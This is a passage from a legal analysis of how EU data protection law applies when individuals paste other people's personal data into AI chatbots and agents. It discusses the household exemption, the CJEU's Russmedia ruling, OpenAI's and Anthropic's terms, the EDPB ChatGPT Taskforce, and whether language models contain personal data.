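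Lawyers' accounts differ on how firmly the judge decided whether the exemption could apply to the website. Information Rights and Wrongs and 5 Essex Chambers both report that it could not. RPC's *Take 10* (2026) reports only that the claimant had a realistic prospect of showing this at trial. RPC's account fits the procedure better, since the defendant had asked the judge to end the claims without a trial. There may never be a trial, because the judge provisionally thought that trying this claim alone would be an abuse of process, with too little at stake, though she let the parties argue the point before she decided.

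The decision does not bind EU courts, but it is useful because the CJEU has said much more about what falls outside the exemption than about what remains inside it. The yacht club's closed groups are a realistic example of a semi-private space. An EU court might be stricter, since the posts concerned the affairs of an organised club rather than the defendant's family or friends.

The defendant also had to deal with an earlier judgment by Mrs Justice Steyn (2024), in *Mark Harrison v Alasdair Cameron & Anor*. According to 5 Essex Chambers, the exemption did not protect someone who had passed a recording to business contacts, because the sharing was commercial, even though no one had made the recording public. A small audience is therefore not enough for the exemption to apply if the sharing is for business.

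### Five things Ben might do

The cases suggest three questions about a private user. Does the user make the data available to an indefinite number of people? Does the activity reach beyond the user's private sphere, as filming the street or visiting strangers does? Does it have a professional, commercial or organised purpose? Because the activity must be *purely* personal, a single yes is probably enough to lose the exemption. Whether three noes are enough to keep it is less certain, since the CJEU found none of the four people or groups in these cases exempt.

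**Pasting a friend's message.** Ben is writing a kind reply to Anna, which is correspondence. He sends her message to only one company, and although the provider's staff may be able to read it, they are not an indefinite public. Sending the message to the provider's servers should not count as leaving Ben's private sphere the way filming the street did for Mr Ryneš, because email also passes through companies' servers. The last sentence of recital 18 makes sense only if people can use a company's tools and still be engaged in a household activity.

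The exemption very probably covers Ben even if he leaves on a default setting that allows the developer to train on his chats. The strongest counterargument is that a later model might repeat something about Anna to a stranger. But Ben does not publish anything by leaving the setting on, and the developer decides what happens to the training data. The exemption would not cover him if he were Anna's therapist and used the chatbot to plan her next session, even on his own phone at home.

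**Sharing the chat by public link.** Many chatbots can turn a conversation into a web page with its own address. In its question about Mrs Lindqvist, the Swedish court described a home page "accessible to anyone who knows its address". A shared chat fits this description, though Ben may think of it as a private message if he sends the address to Anna's brother. Ben can reply that her parish wanted people to find her pages and that nobody will guess a long random address. This is a good argument as long as the link stays with the brother. It fails if Ben posts the link on a public forum, and it is weak if the service lets search engines list shared chats. A link that opens only for named people would be much closer to the yacht club's WhatsApp group.

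**An agent that posts online.** Suppose Anna is in hospital and Ben asks his agent to find someone to look after her cat. The agent posts a notice on a public website with her first name, her street and the reason for her absence. This is publication to an indefinite number of people, and Ben's kind motive makes no legal difference, just as Mrs Lindqvist's made none. But Mrs Lindqvist chose to publish, whereas Ben may have expected the agent to write to a few friends.

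Ben's choice matters instead for whether he determined the purposes and means of the posting. If he told the agent to advertise, or knew that it could post without asking him, he probably did, and the exemption does not cover him. If the agent did something he had no reason to expect, his better argument is that he was not the controller of that step. He could more easily defend a notice in a closed group for his neighbours as a household matter.

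Ben sometimes uses his private email address for work, so his mailbox holds messages from friends alongside complaints from his employer's customers. He asks an AI agent to summarise last week's email. One view is that the work email takes the whole summary outside the household exemption. Mr Ryneš's security camera fell outside the exemption even though it also filmed his own front door, and recital 18 requires that there be no connection to a professional activity. The other view is that the summary consists of many operations, and the exemption still covers those involving the friends' messages. The CJEU's ruling on the Like button lends some support to this view because it assessed who was a controller separately for each operation, although it concerned a different question.

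Treating private and work emails separately seems more sensible, because otherwise one email from a colleague would bring years of private correspondence under the GDPR. But this works only if someone distinguishes between them, which Ben does not do when he gives the agent access to everything. The problem largely disappears if he uses a separate work account and keeps the agent out of it.

**Recording guests.** Ben has friends to dinner and lets an app record and summarise the conversation to help him remember a recipe and a film someone recommended. The household exemption should apply because his dining room is not a public space, he keeps the recording to himself, and he has no professional purpose. It would not apply if he put the summary on a public blog, if the guests were his clients, or if he recorded people in the street.

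The exemption removes only duties under data protection law. A guest who objected to a secret recording could still rely on other laws, much as the former commodore sued for harassment, breach of confidence and misuse of private information as well as under the UK GDPR.

### What voice assistants already raised

Voice assistants such as Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant have been recording users' guests by accident for years. They convert a spoken command into text, interpret it, and carry it out or pass it to another service. Anyone in the room, or a television, can trigger one. Van Mil and Quintais (2022), in *A Matter of (Joint) control?*, report that security researchers found more than 1,000 words that wrongly set off smart speakers. Journalists also discovered that contractors for Amazon, Apple and Google were listening to recordings to check their quality, without the users' knowledge.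 A contractor could therefore hear a guest's remark about her health, although nobody in the house had chosen to send it.

Van Mil and Quintais used Google Assistant as a case study and concluded that an individual who uses it will probably be a joint controller of other people's data, together with Google and the outside developers whose services the assistant calls. This joint control covers at least the collection of the data and possibly their transmission. The reasoning resembles that of the Like button case, because Google would have received nothing if the owner had not brought the smart speaker into the house. They regard this result as a sign that the rules overreach. They also doubt that the rules protect affected people well, because it is hard to divide duties between a householder and Google.

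This argument applies to chatbots with some differences. Ben reads Anna's message before he pastes it and could leave out the illness, so he has more influence over the content than someone whose speaker misheard a word. His chatbot also normally receives only what he gives it, whereas a speaker can pick up anyone in the room. An agent in Ben's mailbox resembles both, because he chose to connect it but it opens messages that he never selected.

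The European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's national authorities agree on common guidance, addressed the problem in its Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants. The board distinguishes between registered users, unregistered users and accidental users, who set off the device without meaning to, and expects the controller to inform all of them. A provider that learns it has recorded someone by accident should delete the recording if it has no legal basis for keeping it. This helps a dinner guest, because the company's duty does not depend on the host. The guidance is harder to apply to Anna, because a speaker can light up or make a sound when it starts recording, but she is not in the room when Ben pastes her message.

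The host may well decide purposes and means together with Google, which would make him a joint controller, but the household exemption may mean that the GDPR does not apply to his share. On the approach taken to Mr Ryneš, a speaker that records only inside a private living room is not directed at a public space. Someone who puts the same speaker in a holiday flat rented to tourists has a commercial purpose, and so has a controller's duties.

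### If the user is exempt, what is left for the provider?

Suppose that Ben and the provider jointly determine the input, meaning the transfer of Anna's message to the provider's servers, and that Ben is exempt. The provider clearly has a controller's duties for whatever it decides alone, such as how long it keeps its logs or whether it trains on the message, and none for what Ben does alone, such as reading the reply aloud to a mutual friend. It is harder to say what duties the provider has for the input, which they determine together.

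The ruling on the Like button requires each joint controller to have a legitimate interest of its own, so the provider must justify its part of the transfer whether or not Ben is exempt. But the Court left it to the shop to inform visitors and obtain their consent, because a visit to its website started the processing. In the chatbot case Ben starts the processing, so these duties would fall to him. If the GDPR does not apply to him, either the provider takes them over or nobody has them.

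One argument for giving all the duties to the provider starts from Article 26, which lets Anna exercise her rights against each joint controller. Each is a controller of the whole shared operation, so when the law releases one, the other still has every duty. Recital 18 supports this, because lawmakers foresaw that people would use companies' tools for household purposes and chose to keep the companies within the regulation. The CJEU also interprets the law to give people effective and complete protection, and Anna would have very little if her rights shrank because a friend rather than a business had passed on her message. Finally, the provider has staff, lawyers and control over the product, whereas Ben controls little beyond what he pastes.

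The opposing argument is that a party's duties depend on its influence over the processing. Ben's exemption gives the provider no more say over what he types, and the Court has refused to make a party responsible for operations whose purposes and means it did not help determine. On this view the recital adds no duties, because it refers to "controllers or processors" and a provider must first qualify as one or the other under the ordinary definitions. A service that only carries out Ben's instructions might be a processor, which must keep Anna's message secure but need not find a legal basis for it. It would then be working for a person to whom the regulation does not apply, which is odd, but the recital's wording seems to allow it.

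Recital 47 of the 1995 directive also supports this view. For email services whose sole purpose was to transmit messages, it normally treated the sender as the controller of the personal data in a message, and the service as the controller only of the additional data it needed to operate. Lawmakers did not want an email company to need a legal basis for the personal data in every message it delivered. The GDPR has no such passage, but few people would say that it reversed the result.

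The question matters most in practice for health data. If the provider has all the duties for the input, it needs an exception under Article 9 to process details of Anna's illness, and there is no obvious one. The provider of a consumer chatbot would break the law whenever a user asked how to comfort a sick friend. The GDPR can relax other duties, such as the duty to inform Anna, when meeting them would take disproportionate effort, but Article 9 has no comparable exception. Defenders of the wider duty can answer that companies should design their products to comply with the law, and that a provider that deletes health details at once has much less to justify than one that stores them for years.

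The GDPR's text better supports the wider duty, at least where the provider really is a joint controller, because nothing in it reduces one controller's duties when another falls outside the law. The comparison with email is still persuasive for a service that generates a reply without keeping any data or training on it. It is much less persuasive for a chatbot that remembers Anna's illness to personalise Ben's next conversation, since the provider then does far more than deliver a message. The answer could therefore depend on the settings within the same app.

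The Court of Justice did not have to decide this in any of its judgments on the household exemption. Mr Ryneš kept his recordings on his own hard disk, the Swedish prosecutor charged only Mrs Lindqvist, and YouTube was not a party to Mr Buivids's case.

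## Russmedia: a marketplace answerable for what its users post

Someone who publishes another person's data for anyone to see cannot rely on the household exemption, but that is little help to the person harmed if nobody knows who published it. In December 2025 the Court of Justice decided what obligations the website's owner has in such a case. The owner was Russmedia Digital, whose site publi24.ro carries classified ads for goods and services in Romania. The dispute did not involve AI, but the Court explained in more detail than before when a company handles its users' material for its own purposes, and a chatbot provider's role depends largely on that.

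### The advertisement

On 1 August 2018 an unknown person placed an advertisement on publi24.ro falsely claiming that a woman, known in the case as X, offered sexual services. It showed her telephone number and photographs, which came from her social media accounts, according to the CJEU's press release *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-492/23* (2025). Russmedia removed the advertisement less than an hour after X asked it to. By then other advertising sites had copied it, naming publi24.ro as the source, and their copies stayed online.

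X sued, and the court of first instance in Cluj-Napoca ordered Russmedia to pay her €7,000. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), the Specialised Court of Cluj reversed the award because it found that Russmedia merely hosted the advertisement, had no duty to check what its users posted, and had acted quickly when X complained. X appealed. The Court of Appeal in Cluj pointed out that the copies were still harming her, and asked the CJEU what the GDPR required of an operator like Russmedia.

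The CJEU answered on 2 December 2025, sitting as the Grand Chamber, which it reserves for important cases. In *Russmedia Digital og Inform Media Press* (2025, Danish version), it first held that information about someone's sex life is special category data even if it is false or reveals the matter only indirectly. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's wrong guess about Anna's illness would be health data.

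### Why Russmedia was a controller

The anonymous advertiser was clearly a controller. Russmedia had no say in the text and did not know it was false. The question was whether Russmedia had still influenced the processing for its own purposes, which could make it a joint controller under the test from the preaching case.

The Court held that an operator has its own purposes when it publishes personal data for commercial or advertising reasons that "go beyond the mere provision of a service" to the advertiser (quoted in Woods, 2025, *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*). The main evidence was Russmedia's terms of use. The company did not claim to own the advertisements, but it reserved the right to copy, distribute, modify and translate them, pass them on to partners, and delete them at any time without needing a valid reason. Russmedia therefore did not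 publish the advertisements solely on the advertisers' behalf and could exploit the data for its own ends.

Russmedia shared the advertiser's purpose of making the advertisement's contents available to internet users, so that it could exploit the publication. It had not wanted a false advertisement, and the Court accepted that only the advertiser wished to harm X. But Russmedia had also made it easier to publish people's data without their consent by letting users advertise anonymously.

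Russmedia helped determine the means of processing by supplying the marketplace. According to the CJEU's *Monthly case law digest* (2026), an operator can also have a decisive influence by setting the parameters for distributing advertisements, deciding how they look and how long they stay up, or choosing the headings and the order in which they appear. The judges relied here on the fan page and Like button cases, and on a ruling about search engines, which organise scattered data and make them available to everyone.

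The Court's reliance on the terms of use can be criticised, because Russmedia may never have used the rights they gave it. The Romanian court had not established whether the company had passed X's advertisement to the other sites. If it had, that would be a separate operation, for which Russmedia would in principle be the only controller. In the Court's defence, X cannot see what the company does with her data, and in the terms the company has at least stated what it feels free to do.

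### The view the Court rejected

Ten months earlier, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that Russmedia was only a processor for the contents of the advertisements. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), he reasoned that the technical and organisational matters Russmedia decided were "non-essential means", which a processor may determine without becoming a controller. In his view, Russmedia therefore did not have to check advertisements systematically before publication or stop strangers from copying them.

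Mr Szpunar did regard Russmedia as the controller of its advertisers' account data, and he thought it had to make its best efforts to verify their identity, for example by asking for a telephone number, which would have made anonymous abuse riskier. His approach to the terms of use differed from the one the Court later took. In deciding whether the company was a neutral host, he gave their wording no weight and considered only what the company actually knew and controlled.

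His approach had the advantage of making data protection law consistent with the rules on hosting. A neutral host would be a processor and keep its protection from liability, while a company active enough to be a controller would lose that protection. But it is hard to see an anonymous advertiser as a controller instructing Russmedia. Such a person would not sign the contract that the GDPR requires between controller and processor, and X would be unable to find the controller.

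### Four duties before and after publication

Since Russmedia and the advertiser were joint controllers, both had to be able to show that the publication was lawful. For special category data, this meant X's explicit consent or another exception under Article 9. The Court derived four duties for the operator:

1. It must identify advertisements that contain such data before publishing them, if it "knows or ought to know" that users are liable to place them. It has to provide for this when it designs the service.
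2. It must find out who the advertiser is and check whether the data are the advertiser's own.
3. If they are someone else's, it must refuse to publish, unless the advertiser can show that this person explicitly consented or that another exception applies.
4. It must take security measures to stop other sites from copying such advertisements and publishing them unlawfully.

Removing the advertisement within an hour satisfied none of these duties, because all of them arise before anyone complains. The Court required only that the measures be appropriate to the risk, and an unlawful copy on another site does not by itself prove that they were inadequate. The Romanian court has to decide whether Russmedia did enough.

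Woods notes that it is unclear how far the category of sensitive data extends, how thoroughly an operator must check identities, and which technical measures against copying would suffice. The checks before publication concern only special category data, but the Court also wrote that joint controllers must be able to show a legal basis for any personal data in an advertisement, and that the data are accurate. It did not specify how an operator should show this for an advertisement that gives, for example, a neighbour's telephone number.

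### Why the hosting exemption did not help

Under Article 14 of the EU's 2000 e-commerce directive, a service that stores information at a user's request is not liable for unlawful material if it does not know about the material and removes it promptly once it finds out. Russmedia seems to fit this description well.

The Court held that the company could not use this exemption against a claim under the GDPR. The legislation was unclear, because Article 1(5)(b) of the directive excludes questions covered by data protection law, while Article 2(4) of the GDPR leaves the directive's liability rules unaffected. The Court reconciled the two by allowing hosts to rely on the exemption for other matters but not for data protection. X had also sued over her image and reputation, so Russmedia could be liable under the GDPR and still be protected against those other claims.

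The directive also bars member states from imposing a general duty to monitor what users post. The Court held that the GDPR's requirements do not impose such a duty, but Woods points out that the Court did not explain why. An operator may well have to scan every advertisement to find the few that contain sensitive data.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, has since replaced these provisions. It applies "without prejudice" to the GDPR and lacks the directive's express exclusion. Woods considers it unclear whether the new wording would change the result. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, reads the judgment as suggesting that the GDPR inherently takes precedence over other digital rules, in which case the new wording would matter little.

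According to *When Hosting Becomes Doing* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026), *Russmedia* is one of three CJEU judgments in eight months that limit the exemption. Under another of the three, a service can lose its protection if it uses an algorithm to control how content spreads (Hof, 2026, *The Algorithm, Singular*). Judges in Frankfurt have held that Meta's advertising auction and feed ranking amount to control over content, according to *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad* (Rijo, 2026). A chatbot provider would have further difficulty relying on the exemption, because it covers information that a user has supplied, and the provider's own system generates the reply.

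### How far the judgment reaches

On a narrow reading, the ruling depended on its particular facts. The data were about X's sex life, anyone on the internet could see them, and the terms of use gave Russmedia unusual freedom to reuse them. According to a commentary on LexBlog, those terms and the structure of the marketplace were the determining factors. The commentary also criticises the Court for not clearly distinguishing the parties' roles at each stage of the processing. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, adopted in final form in September 2026, contain a section on the specific obligations of online marketplaces for advertisements with personal data. That heading fits the narrow reading but is weak evidence for it.

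On the broad reading, the ruling covers most platforms because they have the features on which the Court relied. Woods argues that many sites have similar terms, allow anonymous posts, arrange what users upload and earn money from advertising beside it. She adds that the Court seems to list these factors as alternatives, so one might be enough, and she sees no need to limit the ruling to advertisements. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU's Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* finds that the ruling combines established principles and adds no fundamentally new ones, which suggests that it would be hard to confine to one kind of site. Lewis Silkin's *When an ad reveals too much* (2025) extends the reasoning to traditional publishers. Mondaq's *Toward a Two-Tier Liability Regime for Online Platforms* takes the Court to mean that platform operators are generally controllers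 of the data in their services. This goes further than the judgment, which concerns the operator of a marketplace "such as Russmedia".

Germany's Federal Court of Justice evidently expected the ruling to matter for social networks. Taylor Wessing reports that in February 2025 the court suspended a case about Meta's liability for memes that misquoted the politician Renate Künast, to wait for the CJEU's decision.

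The two readings are easier to reconcile if the finding that Russmedia was a controller is separated from the duties that followed. The Court based that finding on the company's commercial purposes and its influence over the publication. Neither depends on how sensitive the data are, and the Court treated the terms of use as evidence of influence, not as a requirement, so the finding probably applies to many platforms. The duties to check advertisements, refuse some of them and prevent copying are much harder to extend, because they rested on the danger of publishing sensitive data to everyone.

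For the same reason, Techdirt's *EU’s Top Court Just Made It Literally Impossible To Run A User-Generated…* (2025) exaggerates in concluding that nobody can now lawfully run a site with user content in the EU. A site has to take measures appropriate to the risk, and only some posts contain special category data. The objection is stronger for a small forum about illness, where nearly every post contains such data and the owner cannot afford identity checks.

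UK courts may take the ruling into account but are not bound by it, because the CJEU issued it after 2020. Woods also mentions an older Northern Irish case, *CG v Facebook*, which suggested that a host could use the exemption against data protection claims.

### Three AI services

Ben could paste Anna's message into chatbots from three providers. One trains its models on prompts, another keeps prompts only for security, and the third does neither. The judgment concerned a publication, so it applies to these providers only by analogy.

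The provider that trains on prompts resembles Russmedia most. Ben wants a considerate reply to Anna's message, but the provider also uses the message to improve a product it will sell to other people. That goes beyond the service it gives Ben, so the provider is a controller at least of the training. It may also be a joint controller of the input. The Court did not limit Russmedia's role to later exploitation of the advertisements, because the company's wish to exploit them was already a purpose of publishing them. Similarly, a provider that accepts prompts partly to train on them has its own reason for collecting Anna's message.

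The argument is weaker for generating the reply, which Ben wants for himself. The Court repeated in *Russmedia* that the operations in a chain must be distinguished, as it had done for the Like button.

If Ben switches training off, the provider no longer has training as a purpose for his prompts. But its terms may still give it a broad right to use whatever he submits, and the Court counted Russmedia's terms against the company without asking whether it had used them.

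The second provider keeps prompts for, say, thirty days to protect its service. The Court gave commercial and advertising purposes only as examples, so a security purpose could also be the provider's own. Some of this storage serves Ben, and the GDPR requires even a processor to keep data secure, so a short log of technical faults may be part of the service. But a provider that searches prompts for signs of fraud is protecting itself and other people, if necessary from Ben, and can hardly claim to do so on his behalf.

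So this provider is probably a controller of the prompts it stores to detect misuse, and it needs an exception under Article 9 to store the details of Anna's illness. That does not make it a controller of the reply. It would be odd if monitoring for misuse gave a company a controller's duties for everything its chatbot does.

The third provider generates the reply, deletes everything and earns only Ben's subscription fee. Its profit should not count as a purpose of its own, because nearly every processor works for money. The words "go beyond" also make sense only if ordinary payment for the service does not count as such a purpose. This provider has the best claim to be a processor.

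The provider chose the model and wrote the standing instructions, so it arguably influences what happens to Anna's data far more than headings and rankings influenced X's advertisement. But the Court's test requires a party to act for its own purposes as well as influence the means. The provider would meet that requirement if it showed Ben advertisements based on his prompts, since it would then be using information about Anna's illness to sell something.

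A clause making Ben responsible for what he types would not help any of the three, because Russmedia could not avoid its duties by pointing out that someone else wrote the advertisement.

### Checking a prompt that nobody else sees

If the provider were a controller of the input and the duties in *Russmedia* applied in full, it would have to search Ben's prompt for health details, check whether they were about him, and refuse to help when it found that they were about Anna.

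The Court's reasons for those duties mostly do not apply to prompts. It stressed that any internet user could see an advertisement, that other sites could copy it, and that X might never get it erased. A prompt reaches the provider's systems and perhaps a few of its staff, and the provider can delete it. Checking identity would also achieve nothing, since Ben is obviously writing about someone else. The provider would have to ask Ben to show that Anna had explicitly consented to a chatbot helping him write her a kind message. To verify her consent, the provider would need to collect more information about both of them than the prompt contained.

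But the Court based the duties on Articles 5, 24 and 25 of the GDPR, which apply to every controller, not only to those that publish. A chatbot provider surely ought to know that people write to it about sick friends, so it must plan for such data when it designs the service, even if the right measures are different. It could detect health details to keep them out of its logs, the chatbot's memory and its training data, and still answer Ben.

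Even with such filtering, the provider would still lack an exception under Article 9, so a strict reader could argue that it must refuse the prompt. *Russmedia* does not resolve this question, but it makes it harder for a provider that is a controller to argue that it merely received what a user sent.

The Court also had a reason for identifying advertisers that doesn't depend on publication. Joint controllers must divide their duties, which they can't do if one is anonymous to the other. This could be a problem for a chatbot that people can use without an account. If Ben is exempt, he has no duties to divide. But if a parish volunteer uses the chatbot to write up parishioners' news for a public website, and the volunteer and the provider are joint controllers of the input, the provider might need to know who the volunteer is.

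The duties fit much better when a user makes something private public. If Ben turns his chat about Anna into a web page that anyone can open, the provider hosts the page, designs it, and decides how long it stays up and whether search engines may list it. The provider is then in much the same position as publi24.ro, at least if it gains something from the page beyond serving Ben, such as advertising or new customers. It could reasonably be required to check the page for health details before creating the link, ask whether Anna has agreed, and refuse if she has not.

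Ben's agent could also post the notice about Anna's cat, which mentions Anna's hospital stay, on a marketplace like publi24.ro. Because the agent is not a person and cannot be the advertiser, the marketplace would have to establish that Ben is behind the notice. It would then have to reject the notice unless he could show Anna's explicit consent.

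## ChatGPT: who answers for what people type into a consumer chatbot

Ben enters into a contract with OpenAI, ChatGPT's provider, when he uses the chatbot. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which apply to individuals in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the United Kingdom, make him responsible for his "Content", which includes both what he types and what the chatbot answers. He also guarantees that he has "all rights, licences, and permissions needed" to provide his input. So when he pastes Anna's message, he promises OpenAI that he was entitled to do so, although he has never asked her.

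Anthropic, which provides the chatbot Claude, requires nearly the same promise in its consumer terms. The terms also make users responsible for all "Actions", which include what they direct Claude to do in outside services.

Such a promise applies only between Ben and the provider. If he breaks the terms, OpenAI can suspend or close his account. OpenAI requires businesses, but not consumers, to cover the cost of other people's claims against it. Anna has not agreed to the terms, so they cannot take away her rights against OpenAI.

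OpenAI may also use Ben's content to improve its services, including to train its models, unless he switches training off in his account settings. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic may also train on consumers' conversations by default, and opting out does not cover conversations that the user rates or that Anthropic reviews for safety. That summary describes the contract with Anthropic's American company, so terms for Europeans may differ. Both companies make users responsible for text that the companies may use for their own products.

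### OpenAI's account of its own role

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), last updated on 24 August, names OpenAI Ireland as the controller for people living in the EEA or Switzerland. For everyone else, including people in the UK, the controller is the US company OpenAI OpCo. In *Generative AI* (2023), CEDPO, a confederation of data protection officers' associations, read ChatGPT's data processing terms as making the user the controller and OpenAI only a processor, and warned its members that this was a "buyer beware" market. CEDPO was writing for organisations, and OpenAI still handles business customers' content under separate agreements.

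In the policy, OpenAI gives a legal basis for each purpose. To answer prompts, it relies on the need to perform "a contract with you". To train on chats, it relies on legitimate interests, which is also its main basis for monitoring them for misuse. OpenAI also shows advertisements on its Free and Go plans. If Ben consents to personalised ones, OpenAI uses his past chats to choose them. If he refuses, it may still use the current chat to choose a generic one, unless he picks a free version with no advertisements and tighter limits.

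These bases suit Ben but not Anna, who has not agreed to the contract or given consent. OpenAI also defines personal data in the policy as data "relating to you", so it is unclear whether it accepts that it is the controller of what Ben's prompts reveal about Anna. OpenAI does mention non-users in connection with address books. If Ben uploads his contacts, OpenAI checks which of them have accounts and tells him when others join.

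OpenAI's role depends on what it does, regardless of what it writes in its policy. If Ben has a free account and his conversation about Anna's illness affects which advertisement he sees, OpenAI is pursuing its own purpose under the test in *Russmedia*.

### The Taskforce: a company keeps its own risks

Until February 2024 OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU, so no single authority was in charge of supervising it. Authorities in several countries investigated ChatGPT, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) set up a taskforce to help them cooperate. Its report of 23 May 2024 contains preliminary views that do not prejudge any national investigation, as PONT Data&Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) notes.

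*Data subjects as controllers*, by the lawyers Moerel and Storm, quotes the key passage at length. In it, the Taskforce inferred from the duty to process data fairly in Article 5(1)(a) of the GDPR that a company must not pass the risks of its business on to data subjects, for example through a clause that makes them responsible for their chat inputs. When a company opens a chatbot to the public, the Taskforce wrote, "it should be assumed that individuals will sooner or later input personal data". OpenAI also stays responsible when the model absorbs such data and passes them on to other users, and it cannot defend itself by pointing to a rule against entering personal data.

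So Ben's guarantee does not release OpenAI from its duties to Anna. Eighteen months later, in *Russmedia*, the Court of Justice similarly held the marketplace responsible for an advertisement that someone else had written. The Taskforce's view also means that a company that must expect users to write about sick friends has to plan for it, for instance by deciding what its systems will do with such messages.

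However, by relying on Article 5, which makes the *controller* responsible for fairness, the Taskforce assumed that OpenAI was a controller. A provider that says it only carries out its users' instructions could reply that the duty falls on someone else. The Taskforce's example also concerns inputs that end up in a model and come out again in strangers' chats. It gives much less guidance about a reply that only Ben sees.

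The Taskforce also considered OpenAI's reliance on legitimate interests to train on users' content. According to the law firm Ashurst, the Taskforce stressed that ChatGPT users should be clearly told about this training and be able to opt out. Neither safeguard covers Anna. Article 21 of the GDPR gives her a right to object when a controller relies on legitimate interests, but she can hardly use it without knowing that Ben pasted her message.

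### Hamburg: a model that contains no one's data

Two months later, the Hamburg data protection authority's discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) took a technical approach to the question, starting with how a language model stores what it has learned.

Before training, software cuts all text into short pieces called tokens. The name "Mia Müller", for example, becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts billions of numbers that represent how tokens relate, such as how often "ller" follows "Mü" in a given context. The finished model has no entry for Mia Müller that anyone could look up. It builds each sentence about her anew from tokens that it also uses for other words.

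The authority compared the text fragments in a language model with identifiers in the Court of Justice's case law. An IP address or a vehicle identification number can be personal data because its function is to point to a particular device or car, and through it to a person. The authority argued that neither a fragment such as "ller" nor its statistical relationship with other fragments points to anyone. It concluded that a language model stores no personal data.

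One objection is that researchers have made models reproduce personal details from their training data. The authority answered that such attacks usually take disproportionate effort and might be illegal in Germany, and that the Court disregards such means of identification. One research project spent only 200 dollars on 25 million queries, but the authority pointed out that this figure leaves out the expertise and time involved, and the work of comparing the replies with nine terabytes of training data.

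This answer is not entirely convincing. Researchers need the comparison to prove that a sentence came from the training data, but a stranger who receives a true statement about Anna's illness learns about it even if no one proves where the statement came from.

The authority concluded that people cannot demand access to, or correction of, personal data in the model itself, because the model contains none. But they can make such demands about the input and output of the chatbot or other system built around the model, and should direct them to the "responsible provider or deployer". In one of the paper's examples, someone types their name into a company's or public authority's chatbot and gets false information about themselves. The organisation that runs the chatbot then has to deal with requests for access, correction and, where applicable, erasure.

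### Does anyone answer for Ben's prompt?

Moerel and Storm object that this leaves a gap when a company offers a chatbot directly to consumers. They read the Hamburg position as making deployers, not the model's provider, responsible for inputs and outputs. If the consumer is the only deployer, Ben would be the controller of his prompts. But the household exemption usually takes people like him outside the GDPR. If the provider isn't responsible either, nobody would have to respond to Anna.

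The problem is real, but Ben's exemption does not cover the provider. Under Recital 18, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. Whether the provider has duties therefore depends on its own part in the processing.

The Hamburg DPA probably did not mean to release OpenAI from responsibility either. The authority named providers as well as deployers, and its examples all concern companies or public authorities. It distinguished the model from the system around it, not a company from its customers. OpenAI both develops the model and runs the chatbot it offers to the public. On the Hamburg view, it has no duties for the stored model, but by analogy with the company in the example, it is responsible for prompts and replies. The authority is also unlikely to have thought of Ben as a deployer, because the AI Act's definition excludes personal use.

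Moerel and Storm's objection is stronger for a provider that only answers prompts, because it might be just Ben's processor. The duties to give access and to erase data fall on controllers, and Ben, who would then be the only controller, would be exempt. Recital 18 does not turn a processor into a controller.

Moerel and Storm would use the Taskforce's fairness principle to close the gap in responsibility, and they consider it irrelevant whether the household exemption applies. But only a controller has a duty of fairness, so the principle cannot show that the provider is a controller.

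Their comparison with social networks is more persuasive. Networks had argued that users published the data and should be responsible for them. In 2009 the group of EU data protection authorities that preceded the EDPB rejected this. It regarded the networks as controllers because they provided the means of processing and basic services such as registering and deleting accounts. Most users remained exempt, but not those who acted for a company, pursued commercial, political or charitable aims, or opened their profiles to all members. The regulators thus accepted that a company can be responsible even when the user is exempt. However, the Court of Justice has since developed a stricter test, under which a company must influence the processing for its own purposes.

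Moerel and Storm also argue that an individual has no meaningful influence over a chatbot except by choosing to use it. Ben has no such influence over storage or training, but he did decide to include the sentence about Anna's illness. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that users know best what they will do with an AI system, developers know the limits of their models, and no one sees the whole chain. They conclude that it would be a mistake to place the full burden on any one party. Ben knows the message came from a friend in confidence, and OpenAI knows who will read it and how long it will keep it.

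### When a model contains personal data

The authorities disagreed about the Hamburg position. Denmark's regulator had taken the same view in October 2023, when it compared a model to a statistical report. But in October 2024 the authority in Baden-Württemberg, another German state, considered that a person may be identifiable from the numbers in which an AI system encodes data, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*.

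By then the Irish authority had asked the EDPB for a common position. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted on 17 December, rejects the general rule from Hamburg. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even though no one can read it directly, so authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone will extract personal data about people in the training data or obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not, taking into account all means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

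A developer cannot meet the second condition just by arguing that attacks take too much effort, because a user can come across personal data by accident. The Board added that some models can never be anonymous, such as one adjusted to imitate a particular person's voice.

Suppose OpenAI trains a model on Ben's chat. Whether the model then contains Anna's data depends on factors such as how OpenAI selected the training data, what identifying details it removed, and how well the model resists extraction. OpenAI writes in its privacy policy that it removes the link between chats and the user's account before training. That protects Ben, but Anna's name may be in the text itself, and OpenAI promises only that de-identified data will no longer identify "you". Removing the link can even leave Anna worse off, because OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, but not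 if it has already separated the content from the account for training. If Anna asks Ben to delete the chat a month later, deleting it may not remove her data from OpenAI's systems.

The Board also said that if a developer trained a model on data it had no right to use, and the model is not anonymous, the developer's later use of the model may be unlawful too, depending on the circumstances. Another company that uses the model should first check whether the developer trained it lawfully. If the model is anonymous, the earlier violation does not affect its later use. The Hamburg DPA concluded that unlawful training does not affect the later use of any language model, although it agreed that the training itself must comply with the GDPR.

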